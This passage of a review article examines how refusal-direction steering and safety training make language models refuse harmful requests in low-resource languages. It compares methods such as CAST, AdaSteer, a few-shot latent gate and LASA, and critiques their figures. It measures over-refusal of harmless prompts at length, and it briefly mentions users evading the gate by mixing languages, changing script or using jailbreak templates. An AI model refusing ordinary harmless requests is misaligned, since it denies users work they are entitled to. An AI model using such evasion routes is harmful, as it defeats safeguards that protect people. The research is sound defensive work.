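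Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B and added three low-resource languages, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The English vector cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. It therefore works only partially in Bashkir and Tajik, as it did in Yoruba. These figures count any answer that is not a refusal as compliance, so some of the remaining compliance may be useless text.

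At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir refusal direction was perpendicular to the English one, yet adding the English vector more than halved compliance. Evidently, steering can work in a language even if the model doesn't represent harm in that language along the English direction. It may be enough that later layers turn the added signal into a refusal, which would explain how steering can help in languages such as Hausa, where Oppong and colleagues found almost none of the English direction.

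The vector came from layer 30, which may still have been a poor choice. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25. Steering at those layers might work better.

Vectors computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts were much less useful. Removing the Bashkir vector was meant to raise compliance, but compliance in English was only 6% afterward, and compliance in Bashkir fell from 88% to 72%. When a model refuses almost nothing in a language, the difference between its average hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts probably reflects topic more than refusal. In that case, English prompts are a better source for the vector, even for steering in Bashkir.

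Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ivanova reports how often the steered models refused harmless prompts. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0% compliance in both studies.

### Four African languages

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and measured refusals of harmless prompts for only some of them. The refusal vector came from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts. The main target languages were Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, a Nigerian language with over two million speakers.

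The method sets a minimum score along the direction instead of adding a fixed amount. If v is the direction, h the hidden state and f the minimum, then:

h becomes h + max(0, f − vᵀh)v

A hidden state that scores above f stays as it is, and any other is raised to exactly f. Unlike plain addition, this can erase the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction that matters most. In the earlier Swahili example, adding 1 to every score lifted only the harmful average above the model's threshold of 4. A minimum of 4.5 would raise both groups to 4.5, and the model would refuse everything. A real model can still use the rest of the hidden state to tell the groups apart.

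The refusal rate for harmful prompts rose most on Llama-3.1-70B, by 100 percentage points in Yoruba and Igala, 99 in Igbo and 96 in Hausa. Faruna did not measure refusals of harmless prompts on this model. On Mistral-7B, the refusal rate for harmful prompts rose by 75 points in Igala, where the model refused 6% of harmless prompts, and by 25 points in Yoruba, where it refused 8%.

On Llama-3-8B, the ordinary difference-in-means vector made the model refuse nearly everything. Faruna therefore tried a second vector, a single sparse-autoencoder feature that was strongly active on harmful prompts and inactive on harmless ones. The table compares the two vectors. The baseline is the share of harmful prompts the model refused before steering, and gains are in percentage points.

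| Language | Baseline (%) | Difference in means: gain | Difference in means: harmless refused (%) | Single feature: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 14 | 81 | 100 | 6 |
| Hausa | 22 | 82 | 98 | 53 |
| Igbo | 30 | 80 | 100 | 70 |
| Igala | 16 | 81 | 100 | 62 |
| Swahili | 46 | 62 | 100 | 20 |
| Arabic | 90 | 21 | 96 | −48 |

Some of these numbers must be wrong, because in four of the six languages the baseline and the difference-in-means gain add up to more than 100%. The single feature looks more selective, but Faruna did not count how many harmless prompts it made the model refuse. Faruna infers that there were few because the feature changed the model's output probabilities much less. That is weak evidence, since a small average change can still turn some answers into refusals, and in Igbo the change was not small.

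The evidence does not support either threshold in Faruna's proposed rule for predicting where steering will fail. Under this rule, steering should achieve little below a baseline of 15%, and above 60% it should do little or even reduce refusals. The single feature fits the rule in Yoruba and Arabic. But Qwen2.5-7B gained 49 points in Igala from a baseline of 2%, and the 70B model's gain of 100 points must have started from a baseline of zero. Arabic, the only language with a reported baseline above 60%, also got worse on Qwen, where its baseline was 11%.

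Faruna attributes the failure in Arabic to a mismatch between Arabic and English geometry. That explanation conflicts with the PolyRefuse results, where adding the refusal direction lowered compliance across languages, including Arabic. The baselines also conflict, because Aziz and colleagues found that the same Qwen model refused 82.5% of harmful Arabic prompts without steering. The two studies used different prompts, but Faruna's scoring may also have missed many Arabic refusals.

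A manual check of 128 answers found that some apparent refusals were not genuine. On the 70B model, 92% of the apparent refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were genuine. On the smaller models, most were statements that the model was unsure of the language, so those models' gains overstate the improvement in safety.

### Why one strength does not fit every language

Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above T, and that in some language harmful prompts average H and harmless ones average N. A push of size λ makes it refuse the average harmful prompt and still answer the average harmless one only if:

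T − H < λ < T − N

The width of this range is H − N, the gap between the two groups. Its position depends on how low the language's scores are overall. With T at 4, the English and Swahili averages from the earlier example and an invented third language give these ranges:

| Language | Harmless average | Harmful average | Pushes that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 6 | Below 2 |
| Swahili | 1 | 3.5 | Between 0.5 and 3 |
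| Third language | 0 | 1 | Between 3 and 4 |

A push of 1 works for English and Swahili but leaves the third language unprotected. A push of 3.5 protects the third language but makes the model refuse ordinary requests in English and Swahili. Because real prompts vary around their averages, even a well-chosen push lets the model answer some harmful requests and makes it refuse some harmless ones.

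Experiments show the same pattern. When Aziz and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B at increasing strengths, lower-resource languages needed stronger steering to reach their highest refusal rate. Faruna tested several minimum scores on the same model. Each cell below gives the share of harmful prompts refused, calculated from the reported baseline and gain, followed by the share of harmless prompts refused.

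| Language | No steering, harmful only (%) | Minimum 30 (%) | Minimum 50 (%) | Minimum 70 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 1 | 5 / 6 | 17 / 10 | 36 / 24 |
| Hausa | 4 | 26 / 12 | 45 / 34 | 55 / 50 |
| Igbo | 22 | 51 / 4 | 55 / 6 | 60 / 10 |
| Igala | 2 | 12 / 0 | 29 / 6 | 51 / 6 |
| Swahili | 2 | 7 / 2 | 8 / 4 | 13 / 12 |
| Arabic | 11 | 7 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

At a minimum of 70, the model refuses about half of the harmful prompts in both Igala and Hausa. It also refuses half of the harmless prompts in Hausa, but only 6% in Igala. Refusal selectivity, the harmful rate minus the harmless rate, is highest at 70 for Igala and at 30 for Hausa. Selectivity is low in Swahili at every setting. With only 50 harmless prompts, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the difference between Hausa and Igala is far too large to be explained this way.

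A developer could use a different strength for each language, but setting the strengths would require harmful and harmless examples in every language, which gives up the main advantage of a vector computed from English. The system would also have to identify the language of each prompt, which is difficult when an attacker mixes two.

In *CEE*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) rotate hidden states instead of adding to them, to make the strength easier to set. Their defence is for models that process images and control robots. They translate about 320 harmful instructions into several languages, group the hidden states into clusters and take the main direction of variation in each cluster. These directions define a small subspace. The method rotates the part of a hidden state inside the subspace towards a target without changing its length, and leaves the rest unchanged. The strength runs from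 0 for no rotation to 1 for a full one.

Building the subspace from more than one language helped, though not steadily. On a test of dangerous robot tasks, a Llama model's defence success rate was 38.7% without steering and 42.6% with a subspace from English alone. It rose to 59.9% with English and French, fell to 51.7% with three languages and rose to 61.3% with seven. The method also improved defence in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which were not used to build the subspace. But Yang and colleagues build the subspace without any harmless prompts for contrast, and they check usefulness by scoring how fluent the answers are, so a fluent refusal of a harmless request would pass.

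### Refusals of harmless requests

Adding the vector to every prompt predictably causes over-refusal, and researchers use this effect to check that a refusal vector works. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) tests whether added vectors make models refuse the everyday instructions in Alpaca. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) adds refusal directions to prompts that models would otherwise accept. Refusals increased most in Llama, moderately in Qwen and least in Gemma, so a strength that is tolerable in one model may be too high in another.

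The side effect appears in English too. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) reports that plain addition raised refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts, in tests of seven models on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. Extra refusals are harder to tolerate in low-resource languages because some models already over-refuse in them, as Qwen2.5-7B does in Yoruba.

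Standard tests of ability can fail to detect that steering makes a model refuse harmless prompts. Llama-3-8B lost only 0.28 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, at the same setting that made it refuse every harmless prompt in Igala. Faruna reports that steering lowers MMLU scores by less than 0.35 points, but the paper's results show a loss of 0.98 points for Mistral. The paper also used weaker steering for Mistral and Qwen on MMLU than it did for their best safety results, and it did not run MMLU on the steered 70B model.

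*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests for such damage. It starts from a harmful prompt that a model had answered, then adds 19 variants with the same harmful intent and ten harmless prompts that resemble it. Five of these copy its structure, and five reuse its harmful words in an innocent context. The team tested four steering methods, including one that adds a refusal direction to every prompt. Methods that blocked most of the harmful variants could also make the model refuse many of the harmless prompts, even when MMLU scores barely changed. Studies that use everyday instructions as their harmless prompts, such as those in Alpaca, probably understate over-refusal.

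Strong pushes can still be useful when the prompt is harmful. Aziz and colleagues added a direction derived from ten high-resource languages to every harmful prompt in IndoSafety, the benchmark in Indonesian and related languages. Refusals rose from 6.0% to 71.5% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 92.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 62.4% in Llama. They set the size of the push to the gap between the upper-quartile score of harmful prompts and the lower-quartile score of harmless ones in the high-resource languages. A push that large would move a typical harmless English prompt well into the harmful range, so their full method first uses a probe to decide whether a prompt is harmful.

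## Can steering be limited to harmful requests?

To avoid over-refusal, conditional steering first runs a classifier on the model's hidden state. It adds the refusal direction, which pushes the model towards refusing, only if the classifier labels the prompt harmful. In a test on six low-resource languages, the best version raised refusal of harmful prompts from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless prompts rose from about 10% to 12.7%. In the same test, two older versions did no better than leaving the models unsteered.

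### CAST

The method known as CAST, from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, uses two vectors. The behaviour vector is a refusal direction, and the condition vector c only detects harmful prompts. To compute c, the CAST team averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each prompt, using 4,050 machine-generated harmful prompts and as many Alpaca instructions. They then took the direction along which the combined set varies most. Apart from a smoothing step, a prompt's condition score is:

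condition score = |cᵀh| / (length of c × length of h)

CAST adds the behaviour vector if the score is on the harmful side of a threshold, and otherwise leaves the hidden state unchanged. An automatic search tests combinations of the layer, the threshold and the side that counts as harmful. It picks the one with the highest F1 score, which is high when a classifier catches most harmful prompts and flags few harmless ones.

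In English, this raised the refusal rate of Hermes 2 Pro, a model with little safety training, from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones.

The score may be too low for harmful prompts in other languages, because dividing by the length of h makes it depend on everything in the hidden state, including parts unrelated to harm. In the two-number example, where c = (1,0), the average harmful English prompt, at (6,2), scores 0.95, and the average harmless one, at (2,2), scores 0.71. If another language raises the second number to 6, its harmful prompts, at (6,6), also score 0.71, even though they are as far along c as the average harmful English prompt.

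CAST may rarely act if its threshold is badly set. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that CAST often failed to trigger in a test on toxic text, especially in the small model Gemma 2 2B. Even the best thresholds gave F1 scores of only 70% to 73%.

### Strengths that vary with the prompt

CAST applies the same steering to every flagged prompt. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sets the strength separately for each prompt, using two directions. Both start from harmful prompts that the model answered. The first points toward harmful prompts that it refused, and the second points toward harmless prompts that it answered.

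For a new prompt, let p₁ and p₂ be its positions along the two directions, measured from the average answered harmful prompt. Two fitted lines turn these positions into strengths:

λ₁ = w₁p₁ + b₁ and λ₂ = w₂p₂ + b₂

h becomes h + λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂

The first push is towards refusal and is stronger for prompts that the model is more inclined to answer. The second is towards answering and is stronger for prompts that look harmless. The formula for v₂ projects the second direction onto the first, so both pushes run along the same line and the second direction affects only how far the hidden state moves. On Llama 3.1, the average strengths for translated harmful prompts were 0.17 towards refusal and 0.07 towards answering, compared with 0.09 and 0.22 for ordinary instructions.

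Zhao and colleagues tested AdaSteer on 100 harmful requests in low-resource languages. The share of requests that the models resisted rose from 67% to 100% in Llama, from 14% to 90% in Qwen and from 1% to 86% in Gemma. With CAST, the figures were 46%, 9% and 4%, which is worse than no defence in Llama and Qwen. But the harmless prompts all came from English test sets, so the evaluation did not measure whether the models also refused harmless requests in low-resource languages.

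*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) learns a matrix Δ instead of using a threshold, and adds a multiple of Δh to each hidden state h. Δ is chosen so that Δh is almost zero for harmless training prompts and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. In the two-number example, a matrix that turns (h₁,h₂) into (h₁ − h₂, 0) does this. It gives (0,0) for the average harmless prompt at (2,2) and (4,0) for the average harmful prompt at (6,2). However, it gives (2,0) for a harmless prompt in another language at (3,1), which pushes that prompt toward refusal. The method protects only harmless prompts whose hidden states resemble those in its training set, so the protection depends on which languages that set includes.

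Canesse and colleagues compared all three methods with unconditional steering on PatchBench, where the harmless prompts copy the structure or the wording of harmful ones. The table gives averages for four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Similar harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4 | 1.6 |
| Unconditional steering | 90.3 | 48.5 |
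| CAST | 72.5 | 19.7 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3 | 16.9 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8 | 10.4 |

Making the steering conditional more than halved the over-refusal, but models steered with CAST, AdaSteer or AlphaSteer still refused many more harmless prompts than unsteered models. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST reduced the share of harmless prompts answered by 26.3 percentage points, while the MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer had a better balance of refusals, but each lowered Mistral-7B's MMLU score by more than ten points. The test was almost entirely in English, with only a French and a Spanish translation of each harmful prompt.

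### The few-shot latent gate

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz and colleagues designed a conditional method specifically for low-resource languages. They had found that harmful prompts in these languages usually still score above harmless ones along the harmfulness direction, but too low to trigger a refusal. Their few-shot latent gate therefore learns what harm looks like from high-resource languages, and uses a few examples from the target language to decide where to draw the line. It has five steps:

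1. For each of ten high-resource languages, compute the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts, and scale it to length 1.
2. Find ten perpendicular directions that span the same space as those ten differences. Each hidden state then reduces to ten coordinates, one for each direction.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which gives each coordinate a weight and adds up the results, so that harmful prompts tend to get high totals. The training data are 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from each high-resource language, plus 32 of each from the target language.
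4. Choose the threshold on this total that gives the highest F1 score on the target-language examples.
5. If a new prompt's total is above the threshold, add the harmfulness direction to its hidden states. Otherwise, remove that direction from them.

The last step uses a single direction computed from all ten languages pooled together. The ten coordinates serve only to classify the prompt. They raised the classifier's average F1 score slightly, from 0.78 with one coordinate to 0.81.

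The paper describes the fourth step inconsistently. In its text, the threshold is chosen using the target-language examples, but its written algorithm uses the whole training set, where 4,000 high-resource examples would outweigh the 64 from the target language. The results below fit the text better, because the target-language examples make a large difference.

Aziz and colleagues use the same push λ as when they steered every prompt. It equals the upper quartile of harmful high-resource scores minus the lower quartile of harmless ones. Suppose these quartiles are 7 and 1, which makes λ 6, and the model refuses any prompt that scores above 4. In the earlier example, harmful prompts average 3.5 in Swahili and 1 in the third language. The push raises these averages to 9.5 and 7, so the same λ is enough for both languages. With a gate, the only harmless prompts that receive this large push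 are those the classifier wrongly flags.

A separate threshold for each language would require the system to know which language a prompt is in, though for some models a mismatch may not matter much. Gemma's classifier averaged an F1 score of 0.908 when calibrated on one low-resource language and tested on another, almost the same as the 0.912 it averaged when tested on the same language. Qwen's average fell from 0.843 on the same language to 0.792 on a different one, and Llama's fell from 0.804 to 0.628. With equal numbers of target-language examples, the classifier was competitive with OMNIGuard, a larger classifier that reads hidden states.

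### Results in six low-resource languages

The main test used the six low-resource languages of the extended PolyRefuse dataset. Aziz and colleagues ran two versions each of CAST and AdaSteer, one with the method's original released data and one adapted to the multilingual examples used for the gate. The table shows refusal selectivity (refusals of harmful requests minus refusals of harmless ones), averaged over the six languages.

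| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| CAST, original data | 19.2 | 62.9 | 10.5 | 30.9 |
| CAST, adapted | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, original data | 12.0 | 48.0 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| AdaSteer, adapted | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |
| Gate, no target-language examples | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Gate, 32 + 32 target-language examples | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

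The paper compares the gate's score of 54.5 with 33.6 for adapted CAST, its strongest rival. But the undefended models average 34.0, so adapted CAST did no better than no defence, and the gate's gain over no defence is about 20 points. Adapted CAST raised refusal of harmful prompts by 8 points, to 51.9%, but it also raised refusal of harmless prompts by about as much, to 18.3%.

The score of 6.8 probably understates AdaSteer's performance, because the adapted version used only training prompts, while Zhao and colleagues tune their fitted lines on a separate validation set. Adapted CAST did get validation data. With its original data, AdaSteer scored 29.4, much better than the adapted version but still below the undefended models. The main problem was over-refusal. In Qwen, this version refused an average of 72% of harmful prompts and 60% of harmless ones. In Amharic, it refused more of the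 harmless prompts (81.6%) than of the harmful ones (71.9%). AdaSteer's own evaluation could not have revealed this, since it had no harmless prompts in low-resource languages.

The gate's results vary a lot between languages. In Swahili, Gemma's refusal of harmful prompts rose from 86.2% to 96.7%, and it refused only 3.6% of harmless ones. In Amharic, Qwen's refusal of harmful prompts rose from 4.4% to 32.2%, so it still answered about two-thirds of them. In Yoruba, Qwen's refusal of harmful prompts doubled to 87.2%, but it also refused 48.6% of harmless prompts, up from 39.8%.

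Target-language examples helped every model, but only Llama needed them to improve. Qwen and Gemma got most of their improvement from high-resource data alone. Llama's selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0 without target-language examples and rose to 41.5 with them. Using the gate on Llama without Khmer or Sinhala examples would have made the model less safe in those languages.

### Harmful prompts that still get an answer

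The gate can fail because the classifier misses a harmful prompt or because the model answers despite steering. Most of Gemma's failures are misses, most of Qwen's occur despite steering, and Llama's are split almost evenly. When the classifier correctly flagged a harmful prompt, Gemma refused 99% of the time, Qwen 70% and Llama 61%. Even with a perfect classifier, Qwen and Llama would therefore still answer many harmful requests.

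The share of failures that were misses also depends on the language. Misses made up 89% of Qwen's remaining failures in Burmese but only 23% in Amharic. Prompts close to the classifier's threshold were more likely to get the wrong response, so better calibration should help, mainly in Gemma.

The failures after the push are harder to explain. The larger Qwen model that Ivanova steered has a similar problem in Bashkir and Tajik. The harmfulness direction may cause refusal only indirectly. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages. Its harmfulness direction was nearly the same in English and the Indian languages, and steering along it changed whether the model refused. But the refusal itself was produced by a change in hidden states in later layers, as the model wrote its answer, and that change was perpendicular to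 the harmfulness direction. If Qwen works similarly, pushing along the harmfulness direction helps only when the later layers respond to it. In Sarvam-30B, weakening a component that suppressed refusal was an effective alternative that took little compute.

Aziz and colleagues also tried the gate on IndoSafety, which includes locally written prompts. Qwen refused 68.1% of harmful prompts, Gemma 88.7% and Llama 60.4%, only 2 to 4 points less than with steering on every prompt. But on questions about region-specific sensitivities, Llama still answered about half of the harmful prompts, and Qwen 39%, after the classifier had flagged them and the system had applied the push.

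### The risk of removing the direction

CAST leaves unflagged prompts unchanged, so the model can still refuse them on its own. The gate removes the harmfulness direction from every prompt it classifies as harmless, which makes a missed harmful prompt more dangerous. In the running example, an average harmful English prompt scores 6 and the model refuses it. If the gate misses that prompt, removing the direction cuts the score to 0 and the model answers.

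Aziz and colleagues did not measure this risk directly. To do so, they would have needed a version of the gate that adds the direction to flagged prompts and leaves the others unchanged. Two of their results suggest that the danger is real:

- **Llama without target-language examples** refused fewer harmful prompts than the undefended model in all six languages. The average fell from 32.5% to 24.3%, and in Khmer the rate fell from 44.8% to 25.3%. Adding the direction generally increases refusals, so removal is the likely cause.
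- **Missed prompts rarely led to refusals**, even with target-language examples. Of the harmful prompts that the classifier missed, Gemma refused 9%, Llama 20% and Qwen 22%. Without a defence, these models refused 70%, 33% and 29% of all harmful prompts. The comparison is imperfect because the classifier may tend to miss prompts that the model would have answered anyway.

Removal can also reduce over-refusal that was there before any steering. Gemma's refusals of harmless Yoruba prompts fell from 30.4% to 25.6% with the calibrated gate. Whether this benefit is worth the risk depends on how often the classifier misses harmful prompts. After calibration, it missed 9% in Gemma, 15% in Qwen and 32% in Llama. For Llama, leaving unflagged prompts alone seems safer until someone tests both versions.

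### Costs and limits of the evidence

The gate adds little running time because the classifier runs once per prompt and the intervention changes one direction at one layer. For 128-token answers, the gate added 0.7% in Gemma, 1.8% in Qwen and 2.2% in Llama, compared with 3.4% to 13.6% for adapted CAST and 8.7% to 10.1% for adapted AdaSteer.

There is little evidence on whether the gate damages a model's other abilities. Aziz and colleagues report that scores on a multilingual version of MMLU changed by less than one point on average. But the undefended models scored only 23% to 35% in the four low-resource languages tested, where guessing among four options would score 25%, so their scores had little room to fall.

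The refusal rates were measured by an automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini, which tends to over-count refusals. Replacing it with a guard model, Qwen3Guard, raised Qwen's measured refusal rate on harmless prompts by an average of 12 points in four low-resource languages, but barely changed the rate on harmful prompts. The 12-point change is large compared with the gate's 20-point gain, although some of it would probably affect the defended and undefended models equally.

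The calibration examples and the main test prompts also came from the same dataset, so requests that merely sound dangerous would probably cause more false alarms. All three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger or differently designed ones.

The team also did not test prompts written to fool the classifier. Jailbreak templates can make a detector flag harmless requests too. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the detector flagged 78% of harmless requests placed inside such templates, but none after the researchers added difficult harmless examples to its training data. The gate's training data contain no such examples. A user trying to evade the gate could also mix languages or change the script.

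## Can training tie safety to meaning instead of language?

Training changes a model's weights once, so that it refuses a harmful Swahili request without steering. But safety training in English carries over only partly to other languages, as the RefusEU experiments showed for Slovenian. Three methods from 2026 try to fix this by making safety depend on hidden states that are similar for every translation of a prompt. All three reduced harmful answers in most low-resource languages. None of their papers reports whether the trained models also refused more harmless requests.

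### A layer organised by meaning

A hidden state reflects both the language of a prompt and its meaning, and the balance changes from layer to layer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, measured this by grouping the same hidden states in two ways. The first grouping puts all translations of a prompt together, and the second puts all prompts in the same language together. They used the silhouette score S to measure how cleanly each grouping separates, and looked for the layer where meaning wins by the largest margin:

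semantic bottleneck = the layer with the highest value of S(meaning) − S(language)

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, the first for language and the second for meaning. Two English prompts are at (0,0) and (0,4), and their Swahili translations are at (1,0) and (1,4). Each prompt is 1 away from its translation and about 4 from the other pair. Grouping by meaning therefore scores 0.75, while grouping by language scores −0.36, a margin of 1.11. In a layer where the languages were 4 apart and the meanings 1 apart, the margin would be −1.11.

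Early and late layers grouped prompts mainly by language, while middle layers grouped them by meaning. Across seven models, the bottleneck was between 44% and 68% of the way through the network. It was layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. In both models, this was four layers later than the layer Aziz and colleagues had used for steering.

LASA, short for Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment, then trains two things in turn. The first is a small neural network that reads the hidden state at the bottleneck and gives a probability p that the prompt is harmful. The language model's own weights stay frozen during this stage. If s is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, the classifier minimises:

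−s log(p) − (1 − s) log(1 − p)

The second stage trains the language model to use the classifier's output z. It relies on KTO, a method that learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. For a prompt x and an answer y, let:

r = log P(y | x, z) − log P₀(y | x, z)

P is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the answer, and P₀ is the probability that a frozen reference copy assigns to it. Training raises r for desirable answers and lowers it for undesirable ones, and its effect shrinks as r moves far from a baseline.

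The model receives the signal z as a sentence. When the classifier flags a prompt, the system adds a note in English that the query is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language. Otherwise, the model answers as usual. LASA therefore resembles the few-shot latent gate, except that it trains the model to follow the classifier's flag instead of steering the model. With the gate, Qwen2.5-7B still answered many flagged prompts, and LASA's training should make such failures rarer. Yang and colleagues do not report how many of the remaining failures were on prompts the classifier had flagged.

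### How well LASA carries over

The training data covered English, Chinese and Korean, and the tests covered ten languages. The attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 24.7% to 2.8%, averaged over MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The rate was about 3% to 4% for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

Most of that fall does not depend on the bottleneck. Training Llama with KTO alone on the same three languages brought the average down to 4.4%. The table shows results in the two hardest languages for KTO alone, ORPO (a similar method that contrasts good and bad answers without a frozen copy of the model) and LASA.

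| Model and test | Language | Before training (%) | KTO (%) | ORPO (%) | LASA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MultiJail | Swahili | 46 | 19 | 28 | 8 |
| Llama, MultiJail | Bengali | 39 | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| Llama, HarmBench | Swahili | 58 | 25 | 23 | 16 |
| Llama, HarmBench | Bengali | 65 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiJail | Swahili | 56 | 57 | 45 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiJail | Bengali | 27 | 11 | 12 | 5 |
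| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | Swahili | 86 | 73 | 56 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | Bengali | 52 | 28 | 14 | 16 |

LASA helped most clearly in Swahili on Qwen, where it cut attack success on MultiJail from 56% to 13%, while KTO alone did not reduce it. In Bengali on HarmBench, KTO and ORPO both did slightly better than LASA on Llama, and ORPO did slightly better on Qwen. ORPO also beat LASA on Qwen in Javanese (1% against 6%) and Thai (0% against 4%) on the same test. Nearly all the rates are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 prompts per language, so a two-point gap is probably a difference of two prompts.

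The Swahili figures also have the least reliable labels. GPT-4o judged the answers, and when people checked 200 of its verdicts, they agreed with 96.5% overall but only 80% in Swahili. Errors at that rate could change the exact size of the gain, but they could hardly explain a drop from 56% to 13%.

Changing the training method gives a better estimate of what the classifier contributes. Yang and colleagues ran the second stage with KTO, with ORPO and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy good answers. The table averages the two tests over all ten languages.

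| Training method | Llama: alone (%) | Llama: with classifier (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: alone (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: with classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5 | 4.0 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| ORPO | 4.7 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| KTO | 4.4 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 4.1 |

Adding the classifier lowered the rate in all six cases, and by more than half in three of them. With the classifier, the choice of training method made almost no difference.

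Attack success also depends on where the classifier is placed. The team moved it to two layers near Llama's input and two near its output, and attack success rose with distance from the bottleneck. At the final layer it averaged 8.0%, worse than KTO with no classifier. This fits the earlier finding that late hidden states mostly reflect the reply the model is about to give. The experiment supports reading harm somewhere in the middle layers, but the team tested only four alternatives, so it cannot show that the silhouette formula finds the best layer.

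A classifier at the bottleneck can only use what the model understands. Yang and colleagues compared the classifier's accuracy on Swahili prompts with each model's score m on a Swahili version of MMLU, the general knowledge test, and fitted this curve:

accuracy = c(1 − a·e^(−bm))

Accuracy rises quickly as a weak model learns more Swahili, then levels off near c. For the Qwen2.5 family, the curve explains 98.8% of the variation, but a close fit is easier to get with three adjustable constants and only six listed models. The fits for Thai and for Qwen3 were looser, at about 90%. The general pattern is still plausible, and it implies that LASA would do little for a language such as Guaraní, where earlier tests found almost no harm signal in the hidden states. LASA was also less effective when emoji conveyed the harmful meaning only indirectly.

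Over-refusal is the largest gap in the evidence. The team tested general ability with MMLU, school mathematics and open-ended chat questions, and average scores outside English rose slightly, from 40.2 to 41.1 in Llama and from 38.8 to 41.3 in Qwen. As with steering, such tests can miss over-refusal. A model that refused a Swahili question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix would still pass. The risk is real because when the classifier wrongly flags a harmless prompt, the model receives an instruction to refuse, which it has learned to follow. The classifier's accuracy figures do not separate these false alarms from harmful prompts it missed.

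### Making translations point the same way

LASA uses a layer where the model already represents translations similarly, whereas Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, train the model to do so. Their Multi-Lingual Consistency (MLC) loss is an extra term that developers can add to ordinary safety training in English. It requires translations of the training prompts but no translated answers, which are expensive to produce in languages such as Pashto.

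The aim is for the hidden states of all m translations of a prompt to be collinear, meaning that they lie along one line through the origin. The derivation has four steps:

1. Take the hidden state of the last prompt token in each language, multiply it by a learned matrix, add a learned offset, and scale the result to length 1. Place the m results side by side as the columns of a matrix Z.
2. The columns are collinear exactly when Z has rank 1. To measure how far Z is from that, compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₘ, which give the strength of Z along a set of perpendicular directions. A standard theorem states that the squared distance from Z to the nearest rank-1 matrix is σ₂² + … + σₘ².
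3. Because every column has length 1, the squares of all the singular values add up to m. The squared distance is therefore m − σ₁², and making the columns collinear is the same as making σ₁ as large as possible.
4. Turn this into a loss that is small when σ₁ dominates the others, where τ is a constant that sets how sharply it does so:

L(consistency) = −log[e^(σ₁/τ) / (e^(σ₁/τ) + … + e^(σₘ/τ))]

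The full objective adds this, with a weight λ, to the usual loss for safety training:

L = L(safety in English) + λ·L(consistency)

With two languages whose vectors have cosine similarity c, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c) when c is not negative. If the vectors are perpendicular, both values are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With τ at 0.2, the loss falls to 0.04 at a similarity of 0.6, where the values are 1.26 and 0.63, and to below 0.001 at a similarity of 1. The loss does not rule out vectors that point in opposite directions, since these are also collinear, but translations of the same prompt rarely start that way.

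The consistency loss does not refer to harm. The English term trains the model to refuse, and the consistency term makes a Kurdish prompt resemble its English version closely enough that the model treats both the same way. The loss also has no term that keeps different prompts apart, so it does not directly prevent harmful and harmless requests from becoming more alike.

Bu and colleagues trained on 2,835 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of requests with safe and unsafe answers. The table shows what share of answers to 180 other prompts from the collection was safe before training, after direct preference optimisation (DPO) in English alone, and after DPO with MLC.

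| Language | Qwen2.5-7B: before (%) | Qwen: DPO (%) | Qwen: DPO + MLC (%) | Gemma-2-9B: before (%) | Gemma: DPO (%) | Gemma: DPO + MLC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 98.3 |
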